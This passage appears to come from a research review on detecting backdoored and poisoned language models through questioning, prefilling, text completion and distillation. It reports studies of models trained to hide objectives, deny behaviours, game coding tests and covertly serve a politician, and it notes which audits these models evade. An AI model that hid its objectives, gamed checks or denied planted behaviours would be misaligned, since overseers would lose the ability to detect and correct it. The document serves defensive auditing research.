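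*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural test of belief. Under this test, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. A tester could apply it by letting a coding agent decide which of its programs to send to a security scanner. If the agent held back mainly the programs with the planted flaw, it would be acting on information about the flaw. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is that the agent is unaware of the flaw.

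### A confession that the tester begins

Some models deny a behaviour until a tester writes the first words of the reply and has the model continue from there. Researchers call this prefilling, and Sheshadri and colleagues compare it to putting words in the model's mouth. What prefilling reveals depends on the words the tester chooses. Cooney and colleagues regard "The answer is" as fairly harmless but warn that an opening containing part of the answer may change what the model believes. An opening such as "Yes, I was trained to write insecure code whenever" may lead even an unpoisoned model to make up a trigger.

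Smith and colleagues describe a case in which a system prompt identified Google's Gemini as Qwen, a rival model, and Gemini was then very hard to convince otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. A prefilled confession could also be sincere but false.

The tester should give the same opening to a clean copy. If only the poisoned model names a trigger, and the trigger works, then the model already contained that information when it answered "no", and the "no" came from either failed elicitation or some form of denial. Testing a copy from before any denial training would help to distinguish the two, because that copy should answer "yes" to the plain question if trained denial was the cause.

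### A confession to something the model never learned

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from another model that had no hidden behaviour, then pressed it to name its goal. It often invented one, such as keeping users engaged or promoting the fictional company it had been told was its developer. These invented goals happened to resemble two of the study's 14 hidden behaviours, and a judge looking for either of those two counted up to 16.5% of the answers as confessions. The pressing question caused most of these false confessions, since the model had already given such answers 9% and 6.5% of the time before the fine-tuning.

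Such a confession is false, but it is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. It is usually called confabulation, which in people means filling a gap in memory with an invented account that the speaker takes to be true. A poisoned model could also confabulate an answer that happens to be right. That answer would lack grounding, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defines as a causal link between the internal property and the report, such that changing the property would change the report. A researcher can test for grounding by training several copies of a model with different triggers and asking each copy to name its trigger. If they all name the same one, the answer comes from something they share and not from the backdoor.

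## What a model can say about its own training

A poisoned model may be unable to answer questions about its training even if nobody has trained it to deny anything. Its weights hold no record of the training examples, so its answers have to be based on the tendencies those examples produced and on general information about AI models.

A model can answer questions about itself fluently by drawing on general text about AI. The web is full of descriptions of how chatbots behave, and post-training teaches a model to present itself as a good assistant. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, observe that a model tends to answer general questions about itself with claims such as "I am helpful and harmless". That text doesn't mention the examples an attacker slipped into one fine-tuning dataset. To report what it learned from those examples,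 the model has to describe its own habit, which is harder for the trigger than for the payload.

### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern across 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

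The researchers could not see GPT-4's training data, so they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time. It never did so when the sentences put the name first, and the correct name was then no more probable than a random one. The model could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in its prompt, so it did not lack the logic.

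For a backdoor, the poisoned examples put the trigger before the payload, so training raises P(payload | trigger). A tester who asks for the trigger needs the model to have a high P(trigger | payload). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(trigger | payload) = P(payload | trigger) × P(trigger) ÷ P(payload)

But a language model does not apply this formula to its own predictions. It computes each probability from the text in front of it, and training can raise one without raising the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models learn to answer reversed questions only if training makes them predict the item that the question asks for. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Fine-tuning often doesn't train the model to predict the trigger, because the trigger is in the user's message and many developers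 compute the loss only on the assistant's reply.

Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues comes closer to a backdoor. They trained Llama models on instructions that paired a question with an answer, along with examples that used many of the pairs. When the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", the models correctly answered more than 80% of the questions they had seen only in instructions. When the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", they correctly answered less than 7% of such questions, probably by chance.

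The reversal curse applies to any relation that has a valid inverse, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). Some backdoors hardly have a valid inverse. For example, Shen and colleagues' coding model sometimes wrote vulnerable code without the trigger, so the trigger is only one of several true answers to "What makes you write vulnerable code?"

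Newer models handle reversed facts much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). For facts it could complete in their original context, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, which suggests that models often store the connection but fail to retrieve it.

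These results may not carry over to a secret trigger. Other web pages probably state many Wikipedia facts in the opposite order, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the problem. But a trigger such as four nonsense words appears only in the poisoned data, always before the payload. Shen and colleagues found that their poisoned models never named the trigger without further training, and attributed this failure mainly to the reversal curse.

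### Describing a habit

Asking a model about the payload avoids this difficulty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices between lotteries. When asked about their attitude to such choices, the models called themselves risk-seeking, although the training data contained only examples of the behavior.

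Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces such self-descriptions. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The simplest kind changes the output of one layer from Wx to

Wx + k(a · x)b

where x is the layer's input, W its original weights, k a constant, and a and b vectors learned in training. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction, b, to the model's internal activity.

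Researchers found that training a small adapter on insecure code was enough for a coding model to correctly describe its code as insecure in 85% of its answers to questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?". With a far larger adapter spread over every layer, the figure was 82%. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a fixed vector, which they added regardless of the input. The model still described its code as insecure 76% or 87% of the time, depending on how they had obtained the vector.

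*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats a similar result for risk-seeking models as a sign of introspection, meaning that the model detects something about its own internal state and reports it. A simpler possibility is that a direction associated with insecurity makes the model more likely to write insecure code when programming and to use the word "insecure" when answering questions. The planted habit would then have caused a true report without the model having examined itself.

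Bozoukov and colleagues found that the directions for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated. Adding the vector from one domain produced the other domain's self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. Self-knowledge therefore has no single direction, but this doesn't show which reading is right, because one introspective mechanism could detect many directions. The tables also lack a rate for the original coding model, so the 85% cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio.

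*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports results that a simple association could not explain. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with random preferences. One, "Macbeth", was shopping for a condo and gave each of five features, such as ceiling height, a weight between −100 and +100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each decision-maker without stating the weights, then asked it how heavily Macbeth's choices depended on each feature.

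The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that best explained its choices. The correlation was 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had never seen the choices, so common sense about condos explains little of the accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can describe something specific that it learned only from examples. The reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation. The questions also named the character and the kind of choice, in the same order as the training examples. Nobody asked GPT-4o which of the 100 characters disliked high ceilings, which would have been closer to asking a poisoned model for its trigger.

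### Self-ratings that change with training

If a model's self-descriptions reflect what it has learned, they should change when later training changes its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They made the models broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Then they fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

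At each stage, the researchers put 320 provocative prompts to the model and scored the worst of ten answers to each. They also asked the model to rate itself in four ways. Besides choosing a label and giving numbers, it had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmful and in another if it was harmless. The original models scored below 0.1 on both measures, where 1 is the most harmful. These are the averages after fine-tuning:

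| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings rose when the models became harmful and fell when further training made them less harmful. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was 0.79, but the versions are not independent because they were all derived from three original models.

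The second row shows that self-ratings can be an unreliable way to check whether a repair has worked. After training on correct trivia, the models rated themselves almost harmless, but their worst answers were still far more harmful than those of the original models. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. In the largest, harmfulness fell to 0.18.

Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the self-ratings may result from the fine-tuning. A model trained to give bad answers may start to play a malicious character, and such a character would call itself harmful. The rating would then be accurate even though the model had not assessed its own behaviour.

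### When the character and the behaviour disagree

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found cases in which a model's character and behaviour did not match. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, on six kinds of bad data. Then they showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one and asked which it resembled more.

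Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the well-behaved description. Yet the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% of test questions, and the other two did so on more than 90%. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split.

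The researchers also showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The model trained on bad financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time and its own harmless ones no more often than chance. A model that recognised its own writing should have recognised both kinds. These models seem to have chosen whichever answer suited the character they were playing, so even the accurate confessions are weak evidence of introspection.

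This partly conflicts with the results from GPT-4.1, but some of the difference comes from how the researchers asked. On the four-part self-rating that Vaugrante and colleagues used, the three Qwen models that claimed to be well behaved scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code scored a similar 0.36. A tester who only asked the Qwen models to choose between two descriptions would have missed the rise that appears when their ratings are compared with the original's.

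The subject of the question may also matter. Bozoukov and colleagues' coding model usually answered that it wrote insecure code, whereas Weckauff and colleagues' model, trained on similar data, answered that it did not resemble an AI that promotes stereotypes and gives harmful advice. The comparison is only suggestive because the models were different versions of Qwen, but it favours asking a coding model about the code it writes rather than about its character.

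### Predictions that would fit any AI model

A correct self-description may also come from general text about AI. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by asking models to predict their own behaviour. In one of their nine tests, a model answered exam questions and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject, and asked it to estimate these rates. They then calculated the correlation, r, between the estimates and the measurements. An r of 1 means the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the measurements, and an r of 0 means the two had no linear relationship.

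When the models had only a description of each situation, the correlation (r) averaged +0.04. It rose to +0.24 when they saw the exact test items, but this does not necessarily show even modest self-knowledge, because a prediction can be right without drawing on any knowledge of oneself. For example, someone who says they would run more slowly uphill is probably right, but only because everyone does.

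The researchers therefore showed the models the same items and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Only the subject of the question changed. If a model had private information about itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better when the question was about itself. It did not:

| Source of the prediction | Average r with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with a description only | +0.04 |
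| The model, asked about itself, with the test items | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, with the test items | +0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models, with no questions asked | +0.53 |

The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance. The fourth row is more informative, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. A model's answers also matched its own behaviour (+0.27) barely better than they matched other models' behaviour (+0.25).

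This would prove little if all models behaved alike, because there would be no individual behavior to predict. Models did behave nearly alike on exams, where only about 4% of the reliable variation in performance was specific to the model. In tests of whether agents broke company policy, about 97% of it was specific to the model, but models still predicted their own behavior poorly, with an r of +0.11 even when they saw the test items. However, those items showed only the start of a long interaction, which made prediction hard for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

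Another possible explanation for the +0.04 is that the models had better information but were unwilling to give it. Many said that they would never misbehave, whatever the situation, and the researchers scored a constant answer as zero. To check this explanation, the researchers used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in, then repeated the question without the sensitive item. The difference between the two answers gives an estimate for the sensitive item without the model having to admit to it. In four of the tests, on six small and medium-sized models, these estimates were no better (r = 0.00), so reluctance to admit bad behaviour is unlikely to be the main problem.

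The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was the favourable bias mentioned earlier, which lowered estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Larger models were not measurably more accurate about themselves, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

The study used models that had not been poisoned, so it does not directly measure what a poisoned model could report. Poisoning might make the task easier, because the planted behaviour is unusual and gives the model more to report. But a poisoned model that relies on general text about AI when asked whether it sabotages code will give the same uninformative "no" as a clean one, because most AI models do not sabotage code.

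### Access to internal states

Some experiments suggest that models have private information about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts. It predicted them more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest how this could be consistent with their own results. A model can predict its response to one prompt by running much of the computation that would produce the response. It doesn't compute how often it misbehaves across many situations when it responds to any single prompt, so it can't predict that rate in the same way. Identifying a trigger is a harder version of the same problem. A model might correctly predict what it would do with a prompt that contains the trigger, but to find the trigger it would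 have to search through all possible prompts.

Other apparent successes have turned out to need no private information. A model can often identify whether its "temperature" setting, which controls how random its writing is, was high or low when it wrote a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that another model can do this equally well from the sentence itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which Anthropic researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added a condition that used only the prompt to push models towards the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition, even when the researchers had explained the difference between prompting and tampering. The models may have detected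 that something was odd without being able to tell what had caused it.

Singh and colleagues also argue that private information is not enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and the message could be correct without the program representing its own state in any richer sense. This objection matters less for detecting poisoning, because a simple alarm that went off only in poisoned models would be very useful. The confusion between tampering and unusual prompts is a more serious problem because it would cause false alarms.

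These experiments concern a model's state at one moment, while poisoning leaves a lasting tendency. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) treats reporting a momentary state and reporting a learned tendency as separate abilities. It describes reports of learned tendencies as unreliable in models that haven't been trained to give them.

### From a general tendency to a trigger

The favourable and unfavourable results are partly compatible because the studies asked models for different levels of detail. Vaugrante et al. and Bozoukov et al. gave models a strong new tendency and asked about it in broad terms. Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models how their behaviour would vary from one situation to the next, which requires much more detail. A model could do well at the first task and badly at the second, and naming a trigger requires more detail still. A "yes" or "no" conveys at most one bit of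 information, whereas picking out one phrase from a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), which a vague association with insecurity could not supply.

A trigger may also keep a model from describing its payload. In the adapter formula, how much of the direction b reaches the model's internal activity depends on a · x. If a habit has no trigger, a · x can be large for every prompt, including a question about the habit. Training a backdoor pushes a · x to be small unless the trigger is present. When a tester who doesn't know the trigger asks about insecure code, b would be almost inactive, and the model would answer much as a clean one does. This is a conjecture, because Bozoukov and colleagues did not test backdoors, but it fits research cited by Kutsyk and Zieliński in which models had severely limited awareness of their own behaviour when that behaviour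 depended on a narrow trigger.

Naming a possible trigger, such as the year 2024, may help when asking a model about a suspected backdoor. The question then follows the order of the training examples, with the trigger first, and if the guess is right, it may activate the backdoor while the model is answering. If the backdoor affects code, the tester would usually learn more by requesting code with the same phrase in the prompt and checking the result. Questioning the model could be more useful for a long, expensive agent task, because even an unreliable answer might help the tester decide which triggers to try first.

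## Models trained to deny what they were taught

Researchers study trained denial by giving a model a known behaviour, training it not to admit to that behaviour, and then letting people or other models question the model.

### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented for the experiment. One was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish. The researchers trained Claude to give answers that such a reward model would score highly, even where users would not want them, and then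 to conceal this objective when asked.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed despite a long effort. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning in this experiment had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

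The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which kind of access mattered. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later set AI investigators the same puzzle and found that tools for examining the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key. A single investigator found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. The developers had used this puzzle while building the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

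The original model sometimes revealed its objective when the researchers made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, presumably because the denial training had covered only the assistant's replies. This happened in 1.2% of samples, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. When the model had to continue a third-person text about the assistant, it revealed the objective in 11.4% of samples.

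The replication used Llama 3.3 70B and the same training documents. Before the denial training, an automated questioner easily got the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards it almost never succeeded, even when it knew the biases or could write the first words of the model's reply. Having the model write the user's message or continue a third-person text also stopped working, although the researchers had not trained against either method. An auditor therefore can't count on another model having the same gap as the original.

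One of the replication's sample answers suggests that a model might not hide its objective unless it is trained to. The invented biases included a rule that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to such flaws, so the model had a reason to conceal its objective. Yet in this answer, given before the denial training, the model attributed its odd habits to reward-model biases and added that reward models give low scores to this kind of admission. A single answer proves little, but the questioner was generally successful at that stage, which supports the same conclusion.

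### Confessions before and after denial training

Marks and colleagues built a single model, and one of the researchers told VentureBeat that it took months and required new techniques. By February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues had used a largely automated process to build the 56 models of AuditBench, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training denial. The main set consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

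Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Two of the behaviours involve writing code. When given an impossible programming problem, one model writes a program that only returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a full solution. Another adds exploitable flaws when asked to write the code that scores an AI system during training.

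To implant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,000 conversations written to elicit it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To implant it through documents, they used 40,000 texts about invented evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. They then trained the models to deny the behaviour, using edited confessions as described earlier. They trained half of the models only to imitate the edited replies, and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

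The researchers measured confessions with 50 prompts and reply openings that they had kept out of training. These are the average rates that Sheshadri and colleagues gave in March 2026:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions before denial training | Confessions after KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 9% | about 1% |
| Documents | about 51% | about 2% |

The researchers later found a mistake in the KTO training data that made some models keep writing after their reply as if they were the user. They corrected it and retrained the affected models, but the figures for KTO come from the earlier versions. The pattern still seems to hold, because the revised paper also reports that KTO suppresses confessions more than imitation does. Prasanna and colleagues also measured confession rates of 1% or less in KTO models trained on documents, even with a prompt that pressed them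 to disclose a hidden behaviour.

Denial training removed most of the information that a document-trained model's answer gives about whether it has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden behaviour and that clean models never confess. Before denial training, a document-trained model fails to confess 49% of the time, so one answer without a confession lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 1% to about 0.5%. After KTO, the model fails to confess 98% of the time, and the same answer lowers the probability only to 0.98%.

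The demonstration-trained models failed to confess about 91% of the time before any denial training, so that training isn't needed to explain most of their failures to confess.

The instructions for generating the training documents specified that PRISM-4 does not admit to the behaviour. Models trained on those documents still confessed about half the time, so training on descriptions of an assistant that denies its behaviour was much less effective at producing denials than training on examples of the denials.

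Denial training takes little human work because other models write and edit the conversations. It produces a small adapter, which the researchers add to the one containing the behaviour. The training also does limited damage to the model's other abilities. Three of the retrained KTO models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on tests of following instructions.

Cooney and colleagues used an equally simple method for models that reason before they answer. They described the behaviour and the required denial in a written instruction, had another model generate about 2,000 questions, and trained the models on lightly edited answers with the instruction removed. The method did not always work, and they left out one model because it did not lie consistently enough.

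### What an investigator can still find

A model that never confesses can still give itself away by what it does. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each AuditBench model to an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could question it at length and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The investigator repeated this 16 times per model with each set of tools. Its overall success rates included these:

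| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many openings generated automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many contexts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words are supplied, with many openings generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat mainly exposed behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery, which is easy to observe even if the model doesn't admit to it. A behaviour that appears only in a particular situation is closer to a backdoor, and the investigator often never encountered that situation.

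In raw text completion, the model receives text without the markers that set out a conversation and continues it. Because the model isn't playing the assistant, the denials it learned in that role may not apply. The tool raised the success rate only when a second model produced many different openings. When the investigator had to write its own openings, it did not use the tool in two-thirds of the runs and did no better than with chat alone.

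Honesty steering is meant to help with this problem. It measures the difference between a model's internal activity on an honest answer and on a deceptive one, then adds that difference to the model's activity while it answers other questions. In AuditBench, steering made the results worse. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort following these up.

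The success rates are only a rough guide to what a real audit would find. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Allowing the investigator ten guesses is also generous. However, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly digest of research, describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as a weak investigator, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

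Questioning may also fail in some cases because the test model barely shows the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against its own standard before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B.

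### Why documents are easier to expose than demonstrations

Using automatically generated text openings, the investigator identified the behaviour of document-trained models 86.6% of the time when they had learned denial by imitation and 82.6% when they had learned it by KTO. Since the overall rate was 58.0%, the rate for demonstration-trained models must have been about 31%. When models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and denial by KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat.

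One reason for the difference is that a document about PRISM-4 describes the behaviour in words, and a model that has learned to predict those sentences can reproduce them. A model trained on conversations in which the assistant subtly favours Russia would have to work out a description of its own habit, because the conversations don't contain one. The evidence on self-reports suggests this is hard. Format also matters, because the documents were plain text. Asking for plain text therefore recreates the conditions in which the model learned about the behaviour, while denial training covered only conversations.

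The high confession rate of document-trained models is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers tell the model in the prompt that it is PRISM-4, and it may just repeat what it has read about PRISM-4. The training also has side effects that a real poisoned model might not share. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B on AuditBench documents and found that the models became generally worse at telling fact from fiction. The trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being a real person, compared with 1% for the original model.

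Most of the coding attacks described earlier trained models on examples of the behavior, so they resemble the harder cases. If the AuditBench result carries over, text completion should work better on Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor, which the model learned from documents.

A model trained on demonstrations can also reveal its trigger. Some AuditBench models give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behave normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When it had a model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which is surprising because training had adjusted the weights only to predict the assistant's replies. The investigator then made the same claim itself and saw the model's behavior change. The investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a model that had learned the behavior from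 demonstrations and denial by imitation.

### Passing on the behaviour without the denial

A second model trained on a denial-trained model's answers can reveal what the first conceals. Prasanna and colleagues took the 14 AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their denials by imitation, and collected their answers to everyday requests. They then trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce those answers, a process called distillation, and questioned the copies. With a neutral prompt, the average confession rate was 4% for the original test models and 16% for the copies. The rates were 7% and 40% with a prompt that encouraged honesty, and 22% and 65% with one that asked directly about a hidden behaviour.

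The rates for the copies are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the highest value reached at any point in training. But the confessions also helped an investigator that did not know what to look for. Given three randomly chosen answers to the direct prompt, it identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the original test models.

Removing every answer that displayed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the copies did not learn it just by seeing it. One behaviour, growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, cannot appear in a single answer, yet copies trained on single answers confessed to it over 80% of the time. Answers that look unrelated to the behaviour must contain some trace of it, much as in Draganov and colleagues' experiments with hidden biases. The copies picked up the tendency to deny more slowly.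 For some behaviours, the confession rate rose and then fell as training continued, which suggests that the copies learned the behaviour before they learned to hide it.

The method worked much less well when the models had learned denial through KTO or when the copy was a smaller version of Llama. It also needs a clean model with the same pretraining as the suspect model. For a modified open-weight model, the original release would often work, but a developer whose pretraining data was poisoned would have no clean copy to use.

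Denial training also exists outside the laboratory. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research on Chinese open-weight models that withhold or falsify answers on politically sensitive subjects. On 90 such questions, having the models continue raw text without the chat format was among the best ways to recover the suppressed answers, although no method eliminated the false ones. These denials concern facts about the world rather than the models' own training, but the result suggests that text completion is also useful on models that weren't built for AuditBench.

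### A loyalty that questioning did not reveal

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to secretly serve a particular politician. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user had extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician. They also trained the models to refuse when only one condition was met. In tests, each model encouraged extreme acts in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, at most 2.5% of those with users without extreme views, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

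The researchers then tried five techniques. They questioned the models directly, supplied the first words of a reply, supplied the first words of a private plan, had the models continue raw text, and had them write both sides of a conversation. They repeated these with auditors who knew progressively more:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any technique |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
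| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Which kind of user activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Whom the loyalty serves | 17% |

Each rate is based on 30 answers from one model under one technique. A single result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, but zeros across all five techniques and three models make a rate that high unlikely in general. The 17% rate is 5 out of 30 answers, from direct questioning of the middle-sized model, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 34%.

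These models may have been unaware of their loyalties rather than denying them, which would explain the zeros equally well. As Lamerton and Roger describe them, none of the three kinds of training conversation taught the model to give false answers about its loyalties. They taught the behaviour by example and tied it to a narrow situation, and a model is least likely to be able to describe what it learned under those conditions.

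An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a particular person can run the same audit with other names and compare the results. When the auditor knew both the politician and the kind of user, the middle-sized model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the right politician and between 4% and 8% for four others. The comparison is essential because an unpoisoned model can also appear loyal. In another test with the same knowledge, the smallest Qwen gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time without any poisoning. Searching for an unknown beneficiary this way would take far more conversations. Testing 100 possible people under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000.

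A broader bias is easier to notice. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, when Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a hidden bias in favor of a target such as Catholicism, the answers always showed that something was wrong, but they identified the target only 30% to 40% of the time.

Reading the training data did reveal the secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, took 100 random conversations from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate them for concern from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of the top-rated conversations that were in fact poisoned:

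| Poison in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The fall in precision does not mean that the monitor got worse at recognising poison. In the first mixture, 12.5% of conversations were poisoned, and a conversation rated 5 was about six times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. In the last mixture, it was about eleven times as likely. The numbers are far too small to show an improvement, but they give no sign of a decline. The monitor did miss more than half of the poison, since 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned ones. That matters little if a single correct alarm leads the developer to investigate.

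This case was easier for the monitor because conversations in which an assistant encourages political violence stand out, while a subtly insecure program or one of Draganov and colleagues' harmless-looking answers would not.

Audits can also miss behaviour that a model barely hides. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models built to be overt saboteurs. The automated auditor exposed only one of them on its own. A person found the other two by reading the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning.

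### Would a model hide poison without being trained to?

In these experiments, the researchers either directly trained models to give the denials or tested models that may have had nothing to report. None of the experiments shows a model learning a backdoor from poisoned data and then concealing it without being trained to.

The closest evidence concerns other kinds of secret behaviour. According to a summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* gave leading models of early 2026 realistic tasks in which they could covertly protect themselves or gain resources. The rate of such behaviour was 0% for every combination of model and task except one, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 3%. But adding prompts from earlier, more adversarial tests produced rates of up to 91%, and in one case adding or removing a single file-editing tool moved Gemini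 3 Pro's rate between 3% and 59%. A low rate in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another, and newer models may behave differently.

A model seems unlikely to hide a narrow backdoor strategically, because it has to be aware of something before it can plan to conceal it. Cooney and colleagues similarly argue that the most dangerous misaligned goals may require a model to be aware of its goal in many different situations, since it could not otherwise pursue a consistent plan without being caught. A backdoor that makes a model write an unsafe query when a certain file path appears requires no plan or awareness. For such a backdoor, it is more realistic to worry that an attacker will train the model to deny it than that the model will decide to, and the attacker may not need to do even that if the model is unaware of the backdoor.

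## Training a model to report what it learned

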